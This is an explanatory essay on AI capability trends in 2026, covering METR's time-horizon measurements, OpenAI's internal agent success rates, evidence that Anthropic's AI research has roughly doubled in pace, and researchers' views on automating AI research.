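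Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, answered Musk's November announcement by writing that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Driving is partly a physical skill, but the example is also about how quickly people learn. By Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, a teenager who needs 20 hours of practice is well ahead of a machine that needs millions of miles.

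### How long a machine can work alone

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, grew so fast in early 2026 that it exceeded forecasts and then what the test could measure. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In March, after joining METR, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

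She warned against taking the 12 hours literally. The test contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had estimated how long a person would need instead of timing anyone. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. By May METR could say only that the horizon of the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours.

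In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues add tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America, they find that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Those capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to the update's full title.

Agents do much less well on the work that AI companies actually give them. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed its own research tasks without help:

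| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On these figures, OpenAI's agents have a horizon of roughly three hours or less, a fraction of what METR measured for the leading models months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees this as evidence that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, so they leave out much of the mess of real work. Forecasts based on METR's chart imply that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take years. Naam says the gap between such forecasts and workplace data is widening.

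Naam is right about how capable AI agents are, but his case that progress is slow is weaker and depends partly on his choice of an 80 per cent success rate. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of tasks of two to four hours. In October they completed a higher share of tasks of four to eight hours, so the length of task they could handle at a 23 per cent success rate had more than doubled in seven months. That is rapid growth, though slower than a doubling every four months. The figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October.

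The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI calls the benefit "jagged" and says people remain central to its research.

### Keeping up with the results

Mathematicians are already struggling to follow what AI produces. Klainerman complains that OpenAI's October release presented hundreds of results at once, with little explanation of the main ideas or how the results built on earlier work. At a month per paper, one expert would need 25 years to check and understand 300 such papers. Mathematicians can divide the work, but only a few people may be competent to judge any one paper, and they have their own research to do.

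Klainerman expects journals to receive more papers than reviewers can read, which will make important ideas hard to find. Automatic checking of formal proofs would remove part of the reviewers' work, but it cannot supply the understanding that he values, and someone still has to decide which correct results matter.

People had trouble keeping up with mathematics before AI arrived. The proof about the stability of black holes that Klainerman wrote with colleagues runs to well over two thousand pages across many papers, and he considers finding a shorter, more conceptual version his most important goal. AI has made this problem much worse, but it might also help solve it. Klainerman already uses AI to explain papers and check calculations, and he would welcome a complete machine proof as the starting point for a better theory.

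People have fallen behind machines in one respect, because they can no longer examine everything that machines produce. This is weak evidence that machines think better.

### The pace of AI research

AI is improving faster than it did a few years ago. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) fitted several curves to the history of four measures of capability, including straight lines and hyperbolas, which end in a finite-time singularity. It then tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. This suggests that it came from a better training method, which people could have found without help from AI.

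The best evidence that AI itself now contributes comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They concluded that, at least on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

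METR's main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary of the assessment, shows how the estimate changes with the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
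| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The lower figure for all developers has at least two explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's other doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

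METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but calls that figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Anthropic's staff estimated their own gains as much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

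Both figures could be accurate. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and left the other 45 per cent unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. This is the bottleneck that Thorstad and Chollet describe, and it would explain why enthusiastic engineers and sceptical outsiders can reach different conclusions about the same company.

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning in full. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that mattered most to the conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.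 His defence is reasonable, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment.

METR's finding supersedes Anthropic's September report, which found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic had trained but not released. The September report also stated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, a self-reported figure based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Cotra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

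AI can double the pace of research without matching any researcher, just as computers sped up research long before they could write a sentence. Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and McCandlish reports METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. One doubling also does not show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

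OpenAI made a bolder claim in September, when it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. In the November update, agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's claim may still be true, because a system can achieve more with supervision than alone, but the human supervisor is still doing essential work.

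Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the agents' results and rejected both.

Two cases cannot establish a success rate, authors may prefer work that resembles their own, and newer models have since appeared. But the pattern matches METR's tests of judgment and OpenAI's breakdown by task. Agents can write the code and run the experiments but have more trouble telling which findings are worth reporting.

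Klainerman accepts that AI can already improve parts of its own machinery. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, finds better algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and tests each change. He compares these systems to experiments on the origin of life, in which chemists have made many components of a cell but never a cell that sustains itself. The comparison is fair if the singularity requires a system that improves without people. It gives less reason to expect slow progress, because the acceleration at Anthropic happened with people still in charge.

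### What AI researchers expect

Researchers broadly agree that AI will take over more of their work, but they disagree about what follows. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Seventeen described a similar path, from coding assistants to agents that handle parts of a project and finally to systems that run complete research cycles.

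Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often citing a shortage of computing power. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder for machines. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is close to what the 2026 tests found.

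Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People inside the companies attributed the difference to having watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics replied that the companies attract believers and have investors to impress, but neither explanation shows who is right.

The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One author developed the categories alone. The interviews took place before almost all of the 2026 evidence existed, so some participants may have changed their minds.

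The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its timeline forward by five months after METR's assessment and now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

These forecasts extend a trend that METR describes cautiously. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.
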